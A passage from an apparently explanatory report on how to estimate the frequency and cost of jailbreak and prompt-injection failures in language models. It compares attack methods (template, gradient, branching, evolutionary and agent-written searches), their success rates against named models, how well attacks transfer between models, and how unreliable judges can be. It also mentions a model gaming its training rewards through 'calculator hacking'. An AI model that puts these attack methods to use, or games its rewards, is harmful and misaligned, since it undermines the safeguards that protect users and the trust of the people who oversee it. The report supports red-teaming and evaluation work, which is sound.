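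The method extrapolates how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. It converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and takes the ten highest scores. It plots each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then fits a straight line and extends it. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the growth from the top 1% to the top 0.1% predicts the score at the top 0.001%, which is roughly that of the worst query to expect among 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

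To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some errors must have been very large.

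The forecasts took little compute because most of them used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which a tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate in a single forward pass. A tester without that access has to sample replies. At 100 replies per query, a sample of 900 queries takes 90,000 calls, so forecasting saves calls only if the deployment is much larger than 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 queries in total. In three-quarters of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

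They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on more queries from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their samples. The line depends on only ten values, so the forecast can also change with the queries sampled.

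### Newer ways to measure rare failures

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate the elicitation probability from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply based on how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would find no failure 95% of the time. It matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it on most commercial models.

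*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered version instead, to measure events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, this method was over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The typical margin of error for those events was still about a factor of 16 in either direction. The efficiency gain may not carry over to harmful behaviour in large models, because the models tested had only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and the 800-fold figure comes from testing whether particular tokens appeared in the output.

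*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme replies from models that the tester can reach only through prompts and replies. The method starts with random prompts and repeatedly moves towards those that produce more extreme replies. It tracks how unlikely each step was and uses this to calculate the probability. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models including GPT‑5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. The prompts come from mapping random numbers to tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the results compare models under controlled conditions but do not show how often users would see the behaviour.

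OpenAI has the advantage of real user traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes cutting off conversations with earlier GPT‑5 models after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and the forecast failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the study set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, which is also the upper bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure.

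The largest forecasting error for GPT‑5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training rewards that first appeared in GPT‑5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, though they did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

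### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A bound from random sampling does not apply to an attacker who can choose what to send. Even if the shop's assistant answers 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions without a leak, there could still be one sentence that makes it reveal the code every time. If only one customer in a billion would write that sentence, it has almost no effect on the failure rate, but an attacker who discovers it can get the code whenever he likes. Sampling can't rule out such sentences because there are too many possibilities. Yang and colleagues calculate that the vocabulary of GPT‑2, a small model from 2019, allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

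Adaptive search looks for these inputs directly. Testers who don't use it can miss a lot, as CAISI found when its new attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%. However, a success found this way does not show how common the failure is, because the attacker deliberately moved away from typical inputs. Eshra and colleagues write that this kind of search "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". Jones and colleagues add that it can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck on a poor solution.

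A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because each attempt builds on the last. The attempts are not independent trials, so the rule of three can apply only to whole searches. If the same attacker starts afresh 3,000 times, on behaviours drawn at random from a defined set, and never succeeds, the tester can claim that fewer than 0.1% of such searches would succeed. At 50 attempts per search and five turns per attempt, this takes 150,000 attempts and costs about $23,000. The claim covers only that attacker with that query budget, so the tester would have to start again for a stronger attacker or for the same one with 500 attempts per search.

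## What experiments show about the cost of an attack

The estimates so far assume that every attempt costs about the same. In practice, the cost of an attempt depends on the search method, and the number of attempts needed depends on how well the target resists. Experiments published since late 2025 have measured both, mostly on open models.

### Three attacks on one scale

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three types of attack on ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made framings, chosen at random, so each step takes only a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge. In model-written revision, an attacker model also reads the failed reply and rewrites the prompt, which adds a call to each step. Gradient search appends 20 tokens to the request and replaces one of them at each step, after testing 128 candidates.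 It chooses the candidates using the target's internal calculations, so it works only on models whose weights the tester has.

Each attack had up to ten steps per behaviour, and the researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds. They plotted the results as *risk-compute curves*, in which each point represents a budget of one to ten steps. The vertical axis shows the share of behaviours that the attack produced within that budget, and the horizontal axis shows the average computation spent per behaviour. Attempts stop at the first success, so behaviours that are easy to produce lower the average.

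The table summarises each curve by the computation, in TFLOP per behaviour, at which the attack had produced half of 200 behaviours from HarmBench. "Never" means that the attack did not reach half within ten steps.

| Target | Templates | Model-written revision | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before post-training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 52.4 | never | never |
| Tulu3-8B-DPO | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
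| Tulu3-8B-RLVR | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | never |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The first four rows show one model at successive stages of training. SFT trains it on example conversations, DPO on pairs of better and worse replies, and RLVR on tasks with answers that a program can check. On the DPO version, templates needed the least computation to produce half of the behaviours, and gradient search needed 13 times as much. But revision had the highest success rate after ten steps, at 75%, compared with 67% for templates and 52% for gradient search.

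The model cost the most to attack after SFT, and later training stages lowered that cost. A developer who tested only the SFT version would have overestimated the cost of attacking the finished model. Safety training had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, cost 43% more to attack by revision and 16% more by templates than the ordinary version. But gradient search reached half of the behaviours on the safety-trained version and never did on the ordinary one. The researchers suggest this is because the safety training used attacks in natural language, while gradient search produces strings unlike anything a person would write. The cost of attacking the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment among the most expensive and cybercrime among the cheapest.

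Attacking larger models by gradient search takes much more compute, partly because each step requires more. The compute needed rose 20-fold between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model resists no better. It did resist somewhat better, since the success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. With template attacks, the rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

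The gap in compute between the attacks also depends on whether the comparison includes the judge. By the formula given earlier, a 250-token reply from an 8-billion-parameter target takes 4 TFLOP, and a gradient step over 100 tokens takes about 210. Judging a reply with a model of the same size adds about 32 TFLOP to either attack. A gradient step therefore takes over 50 times as much compute as a template step without the judge, but only about seven times as much with it. GPU time fits the smaller ratio better, at half an hour to an hour per run with templates or revision and three to ten hours with gradient search. Someone attacking a single model can read the replies himself, but a tester with thousands of replies has to pay for grading.

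Ten steps is also a very short gradient search. At one token per step, it can replace at most half of the 20 starting tokens, so a longer run might succeed more often but would cost more. The judge was a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, and each false positive ends an attempt early and makes the attack look cheaper. None of the three attacks adapted to a specific defence. For the leading closed models, the comparison between templates and revision is more useful than the gradient search results, because outside testers can't run gradient search on those models directly.

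### How much more a resistant target costs

In TEMPEST, a branching attack, the attacker model opens several conversations about the same behaviour. A judge scores each reply for harm from 1 to 10, and the search continues the promising branches and drops the others. It stops when a reply scores 10. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested the attack on ten models, using 100 behaviours from the public test set JailbreakBench for each model. DeepSeek V3.1 was both attacker and judge.

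The experiment took 97,501 model calls over 14 days in December 2025. Young estimates that it cost about $2,400 in total, which is 2.5 cents per call or $2.40 for each behaviour attempted on each model. The calls were spread very unevenly.

| Target | Success rate | Total calls | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 893 | 9 |
| Gemma3 12B | 100% | 1,392 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 2,619 | 26 |
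| Kimi K2 | 97% | 4,170 | 43 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 7,624 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 8,658 | 206 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 10,325 | 108 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 13,063 | 238 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 24,301 | 333 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 24,456 | 314 |

GPT-OSS 20B took 27 times as many calls to attack as Mistral Large 3. Six models were almost equally weak by attack success rate, at 96% or more, but the number of calls differed more than 11-fold among them.

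Cost rises with resistance, as Young describes, but only loosely. Kimi K2 Thinking resisted the most behaviours but took about a third as many calls as either GPT-OSS model. Pruning is a likely reason. When a target refuses flatly, the search has nothing to build on and its branches end early, while partial answers let them continue. A budget based on the expected success rate alone could therefore be several times too low or too high.

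The table also allows one controlled comparison, between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which share an architecture but differ in whether they reason at length before answering. With reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 42%, and the number of calls per success rose almost fivefold. The cost per success probably rose by more than that, because reasoning tokens make each of the target's replies more expensive.

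Counting only the calls to the target would have missed most of the model calls. For Mistral Large 3, the target received 115 of the 893 calls. The attacker made 663, mainly because it writes several opening prompts for every behaviour, even when one would be enough. For the GPT-OSS models, the target's share was about a third. Counting the messages in the saved conversations would have been even more misleading, because Young kept only the final path through each search. Those conversations contain 14,494 messages in total. GLM-4.6 has 484 saved messages from 7,624 calls.

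The judge, DeepSeek, also affects these costs because its verdict ends the search. Young ran an independent safety classifier on 500 conversations, and its labels matched DeepSeek's on 78.8% of them. In 74 of the 106 disagreements, DeepSeek had labeled the conversation harmful and the classifier had not. If the classifier was right, some searches stopped before they had succeeded, and the true cost is higher. The targets also did not include the strongest closed models. For example, the OpenAI models tested were the two GPT-OSS models, not GPT-5.

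### When further attempts are worth paying for

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to address how long a tester should persist with one target. An attacker model writes an entire simulated conversation, which goes to the target in a single call. A judge scores the reply from 0 to 5, and the attacker uses the better-scoring conversations as examples for the next attempt. The search stops when a reply scores 5 or after 100 attempts.

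To save money, the researchers used a small judge to screen out obvious refusals, so the large judge evaluated only replies that might contain something harmful. They also tested 50 behaviours instead of all 278 in the categories they were studying, because each full run would have taken several days of continuous GPU time. They chose the 50 by measuring how similar the behaviours were in meaning and picking a set in which every omitted behaviour was similar to one they included. This set covered the full list 11% better than a random selection. Testing fewer behaviours makes the results less precise. With 50, a measured success rate of 90% is compatible with true rates from about 78% to 97%.

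The table gives the share of behaviours that scored at least 4 (a nearly complete harmful answer) and the share that scored 5 (a complete one) within 10, 50 and 100 attempts.

| Target | Score of 4 or more | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 62%, 88%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96%, 100%, 100% | 36%, 68%, 90% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76%, 96%, 100% | 48%, 78%, 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40%, 74%, 90% | 28%, 46%, 72% |

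Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that returns diminish quickly and that large budgets are often inefficient. This is clearly true for the two weakest targets at the lower threshold, where ten attempts produced almost all the successes. For GPT-OSS 120B, we can estimate how many attempts each further success took, because a behaviour leaves the search only after scoring 5. Over the first ten attempts per behaviour, there were 18 to 25 attempts in total for each behaviour that reached a 4. This rose to 64 to 85 between the 10th and 50th attempts, and to 88 to 169 between the 50th and 100th.

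So the price rises, but the last 50 attempts still raised the success rate from 74% to 90%. At the stricter threshold, they added 13 new behaviours, compared with 9 from the 40 attempts before them. A tester who stopped at 50 attempts because the returns seemed to be falling would have missed over a third of the full failures that the search found. These numbers are rough because they come from one target and 50 behaviours. The grading is also a problem because GPT-OSS 120B was both the main judge and the hardest target, so it graded its own replies.

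These results suggest setting the budget separately for each target model. A tester could start with ten attempts per behaviour, count the behaviours that have not yet been elicited, and run more attempts only on the models that still resist. The power laws in the previous section predict the same pattern.

### Paying once and reusing the result

A search that is expensive for one target may be cheap per target if its results work on others. If the search costs *F* and applying the result to each target costs *v*, testing *k* targets costs an average of *F*/*k* + *v* per target. Spreading a fixed cost in this way is called *amortisation*.

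In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites the program that generates the attacks. After each rewrite, the program runs for five minutes against the target models, three judges vote on the replies, and the agent keeps the change if the overall score improved. The Standard search targeted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, and the Frontier search targeted GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Each search produced a list of 200 successful prompts that anyone can send to another model.

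| | Standard | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles of rewriting and testing | 36 | 150 |
| Time | 3.0 hours | 12.4 hours |
| Attempts | 1,341 | 5,097 |
| Successes | 579 | 258 |
| Cost at early 2026 list prices | $41.07 | $74.78 |
| Cost per success | $0.07 | $0.29 |

The two searches cost $115.85 together, and judging accounted for more than half of each search's cost. Sending the prompts to another model costs $1 to $3. At $2 per model, the average cost per additional model, including the searches, is about $118 for one model, $13.60 for ten, and $3.20 for a hundred.

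The difference between the columns also shows how much a model's resistance adds to the cost of an attack. Each attempt in the Frontier search cost half as much as in the Standard search, because the targets usually refused and refusals are short. But a success took 20 attempts, compared with a little over two in the Standard search. The agent spent most of the 150 cycles exploring, and needed about 100 cycles to find the two techniques behind 97% of the successes. A tester with a budget of $40 would have stopped before then and might have concluded that the models were safe.

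The $115.85 understates the full cost. The breakdown lists the attack-writing models, the targets, the judges and a small model that measures similarity, but not the coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and read results, wrote code and kept notes through 186 cycles. If the agent cost about $0.60 per cycle, the average for an agent's audit in the benchmark-auditing study described earlier, it would add about $110 and nearly double the total. This estimate is rough because the tasks differ.

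The other entries are estimates too. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri counted the characters in the saved text, assumed four per token, and multiplied by list prices, which leaves out any hidden reasoning tokens. They priced GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as if they were GPT-4o. The total also excludes the work of setting up the judges. The researchers tested the judges on 1,100 replies that people had already labelled, and found that the first grading criteria wrongly marked many harmless replies as successes. The search itself needed no human annotation, but this test used labels that others had paid for.

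How well the prompts transfer to other models matters as much as their price. On five models that neither search had used, the Standard prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, 17 percentage points above the best existing prompt set. They succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to one of the original targets, and 65% on the small model Phi-4-mini, but averaged only about 16% across Kimi-K2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. The Frontier prompts did better on Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4, at over 40%, but succeeded only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2.

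Reusing the prompts is still a cheap way to prove that a model can fail, since even an 8.5% success rate on 200 prompts gives 17 successes for a few dollars. It shows much less about how the model fails, because almost all the prompts use one of two techniques. As with any fixed list, a low score would not show that the model is safe. Individual prompts were also unreliable. When the researchers sent the Frontier prompts again, the replay rate for individual prompts was only about 29% on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the overall success rates hardly changed.

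Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found equally large differences in how well attacks transfer between models. They sent 40 conversations that had worked on GPT-OSS 120B, unchanged, to closed models. The success rate was 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment, strings from a gradient search on a small open model succeeded on only 15% of behaviours when sent to Qwen3-8B. The success rate levelled off after the first few steps of the search, so a longer search on the small model would not have helped.

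*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write complete attack systems as code, several in each generation. To save computation, the researchers test every candidate on a small set of behaviours and fully evaluate only the best one. They ran this process on their own machines and reached success rates of 96% against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. They then reused the resulting systems against closed models without redesigning them.

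This spreads the cost of design across target models, but each model still has to be attacked separately. AutoRISE's prompts are finished text, so trying each one on a new target takes one call. AgenticRed's systems are programs that query the target and use the verdicts to try again, so each new model requires a new search. The price of the design phase would therefore be of little help in estimating the cost of testing later models.

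Reuse worked well on many targets, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper reports 48% in one place and 44% in another. X-Teaming, an earlier attack system, reached 47.5%. Yuan and colleagues took that number and the other comparison figures from another paper, so the attacks may not have had equal budgets.

The design process also depended on inputs that a cost estimate can easily omit. When the researchers removed the strongest human-designed method from the starting collection, the search stopped improving after the second generation. When they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer, the search did not match the original result. Someone without a good published attack or a strong designer model would probably have to spend more, and might still not match that result.

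### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Many published comparisons give each attack the budget its inventors recommend, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack did better because of its method or because of a larger budget. AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that refines prompts for each target separately, originally ran for up to 150 rounds per prompt. In the AutoRISE comparison, it ran for only two, because two rounds already took about five hours per target and 150 would have taken around 75 times as long. Its average of 13.6% on the five unused models therefore reflects only what it can do in two rounds.

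The ranking of attacks can change with the budget. On GPT-OSS 120B, the evolutionary search of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues scored 4 or more on 40% of behaviours after ten attempts, compared with 56% for Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several real turns of conversation. With 50 attempts, the evolutionary search was ahead at 74%. However, attempts are a poor unit for this comparison, because Crescendo needs several calls to the target per conversation and the evolutionary search needs only one per attempt. Measuring the budget in tokens or dollars would change the point at which the evolutionary search overtakes Crescendo.

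The ranking of targets can also change with the attack budget. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used a model to revise attacks on Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, Qwen3-4B was more resistant at low budgets but less resistant at higher ones. A test at a single budget would have shown only one of these results.

AutoRISE compares three versions of its agent, each given 30 five-minute cycles against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numerical settings, the second could also add new attack templates, and the third could rewrite the whole program. In the last 13 cycles, their average success rates were 46%, 64% and 79%. Their costs may have differed despite the equal time, since an agent that rewrites a program may use more tokens between cycles than one that adjusts a few numbers.

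*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares prompt-injection attackers at equal compute. AutoPI works from a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection. An attacker model writes one injection of each kind for the scenario and then revises the ones that fail. The paper compares AutoPI with three recent adaptive attackers, two of which need training beforehand. Counting that training, each attempt takes 0.6 GPU-seconds with AutoPI and 2.9 to 14.5 with the others. Allowing every attacker the same number of attempts would therefore give the other three roughly 5 to 24 times as much compute as AutoPI.

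At equal cost, AutoPI's best version ranked second by success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for tool-using agents, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. That version, which refines an injection already known to be strong, beat one of the two trained attackers, PIMiner, but lost to the other, CtH. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target in the study, Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rates were 20% to 50% higher than its competitors'. Training an attacker is a fixed cost, like AutoRISE's search, so the cost per attempt falls as the campaign gets longer. A developer who runs the same attacker every week could therefore reasonably rank the methods differently from an auditor who uses it once.

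The ranking also depends on whether the tester wants many successful attacks or many different ones. The full version of AutoPI found successful injections for more than 90% of the techniques on its list, while no competitor passed 65%. The same list guides AutoPI's search and defines the score, which gives it an advantage on this measure. But the trade-off between success rate and variety also appears in tests of another system, ASPIRE, cited by Damianakis and Psounis. A search that kept exploiting what worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. The exploiting search would look slightly better on cost per success but much worse on cost per vulnerability.

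A broad search can miss a weakness that a narrow one would find. In a Google result that Damianakis and Psounis also cite, a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, while an attacker restricted to a single technique broke it in 64%.

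## Why grading and checking limit the scale

A campaign with ten times as many attempts has ten times as many transcripts to grade. Judging took 54% to 72% of the spending in the AutoRISE searches. Verdicts can also be wrong, and these errors are harder to budget for than the cost of grading because false successes accumulate over repeated attempts just as real ones do.

Suppose the judge has a false positive rate of 1%. If the target resists all 100 attempts at a behaviour, the judge has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of marking at least one as a success. With 50 attempts per behaviour, as in the example campaign, the chance is about 40%, so a model that never failed would still appear to produce about 80 of the 200 behaviours. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If they are concentrated on a few behaviours, fewer behaviours will be affected.

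### What a flag is worth

When real failures are rare, most flags are wrong even if the judge is fairly good. For example, a judge might grade 10,000 transcripts from a model that fails 0.1% of the time. If the judge has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 90% of real failures, it flags nine of the ten failures. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless transcripts, that adds about 100 false flags. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged transcripts, or 8%, are real failures. Grading 100,000 transcripts would produce ten times as many flags, and still only about 8% would be real.

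If a weak model failed half the time, 99% of the same judge's flags would be right. Testers who check a judge on an easily broken model therefore learn little about how far to trust its flags on a resistant one. The judge's false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of its flags to be right on a model that fails 0.1% of the time.

Judge errors also make it more work to show that failures are rare. In 3,000 attempts without a real failure, the judge would still flag about 30 transcripts, and someone has to confirm that each is a false alarm before the tester can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. Because the judge misses a tenth of real failures, the tester also needs about 3,330 attempts instead of 3,000.

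### Attacks that exploit the judge

An adaptive attacker that learns from the judge's verdicts can raise its score by getting the target either to do something harmful or to write something the judge mistakes for harm. Suppose the shop's judge flags any reply containing what looks like a discount code. The attacker may find that the assistant will make one up on request. Invented codes don't work at the checkout, but they score the same as real leaks, so the search will produce more of them. Sampling thousands of replies and keeping the highest-scoring one also selects for the judge's mistakes.

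Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how often this happens. They ran five attacks on four open models, used one judge to flag harmful replies, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged replies. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.) The human ratings did not consistently rise as the attacks went on, so further optimisation often did not make the replies more harmful. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack described earlier, with up to 10,000 attempts, had the highest success rate by the judge's count but the lowest after the researchers allowed for false positives.

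Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags give a 91% chance that at least one is real. A tester can also grade the final results with a judge that was not used in the search. In the shop example, she could try the code at the checkout.

### How often judges are wrong

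*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, used GPT‑5.4‑mini to judge replies from recent commercial models. The judge scored each reply three times: for compliance, for relevance, and against a checklist of harmful content. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three thresholds. To validate the judge, five FAR.AI red teamers labelled 600 replies, and a second person relabelled 120 of them. The human labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

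After the researchers re-examined every disagreement, the judge matched the human labels on 89.0% of replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of real failures. At these error rates, 97% of its flags would be correct for a model that fails half the time, but only 3% would be correct for a model that fails 0.1% of the time.

The judge's misses could also affect which attacks the leaderboard counts as universal. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal in a domain if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests there. In biology the judge missed 33% of real failures, so an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, too low to count. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some successful attacks, but they argue that the error rates are similar enough across models to leave the ranking unchanged.

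Changing the judge can produce a very different result. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had four judges grade the same 596 replies. Three people had already labelled each reply, and by majority vote they considered 45% harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from that figure and each judge's error rates.

| Judge | Share of flags that were right | Share of harmful replies flagged | Measured success rate |
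|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

This is probably close to a worst case, because the three general-purpose judges are small and Gao did not tune their instructions. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this set of replies to validate it.

Larger judges can agree much better. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT‑4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 3,150 replies in ten languages. GPT‑4o marked 13% as unsafe and Haiku marked 15%, though the judges may have disagreed about individual replies more often than these totals suggest. The choice of judge mattered more in *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn attacks. GPT‑4.1‑mini produced few false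 positives but agreed poorly with people, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

Two success rates may not be comparable even if the same judge produced both. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's error rates can differ between target models and between types of attack. In FAR.AI's validation, the judge's false positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model, so two models that behaved equally well could get different scores.

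### Correcting the count

If the tester knows how often her judge errs, she can correct the measured rate without reading every transcript. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of transcripts that the judge has also graded. In simulations with 1,000 judged replies and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% confidence interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did. The tester can deliberately include a larger share of failures in the sample than in the campaign, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates in both.

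A simpler correction multiplies the measured success rate by the share of the judge's flags that are right. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5‑3B, it lowers the rate from 3% to 2.7%, still far below the human figure, because the correction ignores failures that the judge missed. The full formula can recover 45% for Qwen2.5‑3B, but it divides by about 0.05, which multiplies any error in the measured rates roughly 19-fold.

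The full formula is also unreliable when failures are rare. In the example with 109 flags, it gives the correct failure rate of 0.1% if the tester uses the true false positive rate, 1%. If she uses 0.9% instead, the result is 0.21%, and if she uses 1.1%, it is negative. Measuring the false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 human labels on harmless transcripts, almost four times as many transcripts as the campaign produced.

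Lee and colleagues also worked out when human labels alone would give a more precise answer than the same labels combined with a judge. By their formula, a judge that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies is worth using only if the true failure rate is above about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to be worth using on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, though GPT‑4.1‑mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

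*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrections become unstable when the labelled sample is small, and that labels from one model's replies may not apply to another's. For rare failures, it is safer for people to read every flagged transcript and use the sample only to estimate what the judge missed. That sample also has to be large, since showing that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts are failures would require reading 3,000 of them and finding none. Adding 100 known failures to the transcripts the judge grades takes much less reading. It would measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six points, provided the planted failures resemble the real ones.

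### Cheaper ways to grade

At Opus 4.7's prices, grading the example campaign's 10,000 five-turn transcripts costs $150, or 1.5 cents each. Five judges, as in the Petri pilot, would cost $750. If a small classifier could clear 90% of the transcripts first, grading the rest with one strong judge would cost $15. But each stage misses some failures, so two stages that each catch 90% would together catch about 81% if their errors were independent. A first pass is safest when it removes only obvious refusals, as in the evolutionary search described earlier.

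Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI saved money by testing most attacks on only a few requests. They had 1,500 combinations of attack techniques and 360 harmful requests, so a full test on four models would have produced 2.16 million replies, each needing three verdicts. They first tried every combination on 40 requests, eight in each of five domains, which took 240,000 replies. Combinations that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to 24 new requests in that domain, and those that passed again went on to all 72 requests in the domain.

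The tester can also have two judges grade every transcript and call a third only when they disagree. At the 21% disagreement rate from the TEMPEST replication, the tester would pay for an average of 2.21 verdicts per transcript instead of three. Meridian Labs' guide to Petri, *Interpreting Results*, explains how to regrade saved transcripts without rerunning the auditor or target, so the tester can decide on extra judges after seeing the first verdicts.

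Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each had a 1% false positive rate and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would wrongly flag only 0.03% of harmless transcripts. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often make the same mistakes. On several behaviours, their four judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

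That result is weak evidence of how these judges would grade ordinary refusals, because another judge had already flagged every reply in the set. It is more relevant to second-stage judging, where a judge would grade this kind of reply. The four judges were also older open models, so a tester with a stronger one should try it on some labelled examples of flagged replies before relying on it.

A cheaper judge saves little when most of the money is spent on other steps. One experiment used AuditBench, a set of models that Anthropic researchers trained to have hidden quirks, such as making up citations. An investigator agent running on Claude Sonnet had to identify each quirk. The experimenter trained a judge with about 2 billion parameters to score replies for signs of misalignment and gave it to the agent as an extra tool, hoping the agent would finish sooner. The agent called the judge about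 seven times per audit, mostly to score replies it had just obtained while pursuing its own hypothesis, and still took about 40 rounds.

Sonnet accounted for 97% to 99% of the running cost and the small judge for at most about 0.02%, so only a shorter investigation could have saved much. Telling the agent to use the judge early lengthened the average audit to 48 rounds and raised the cost by 17%. Accuracy appeared to rise from 48% to 60%, but the gain disappeared in a larger sample. In AutoRISE, by contrast, halving the price of judging would have cut spending by 27% to 36%.

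### The judge or the auditor

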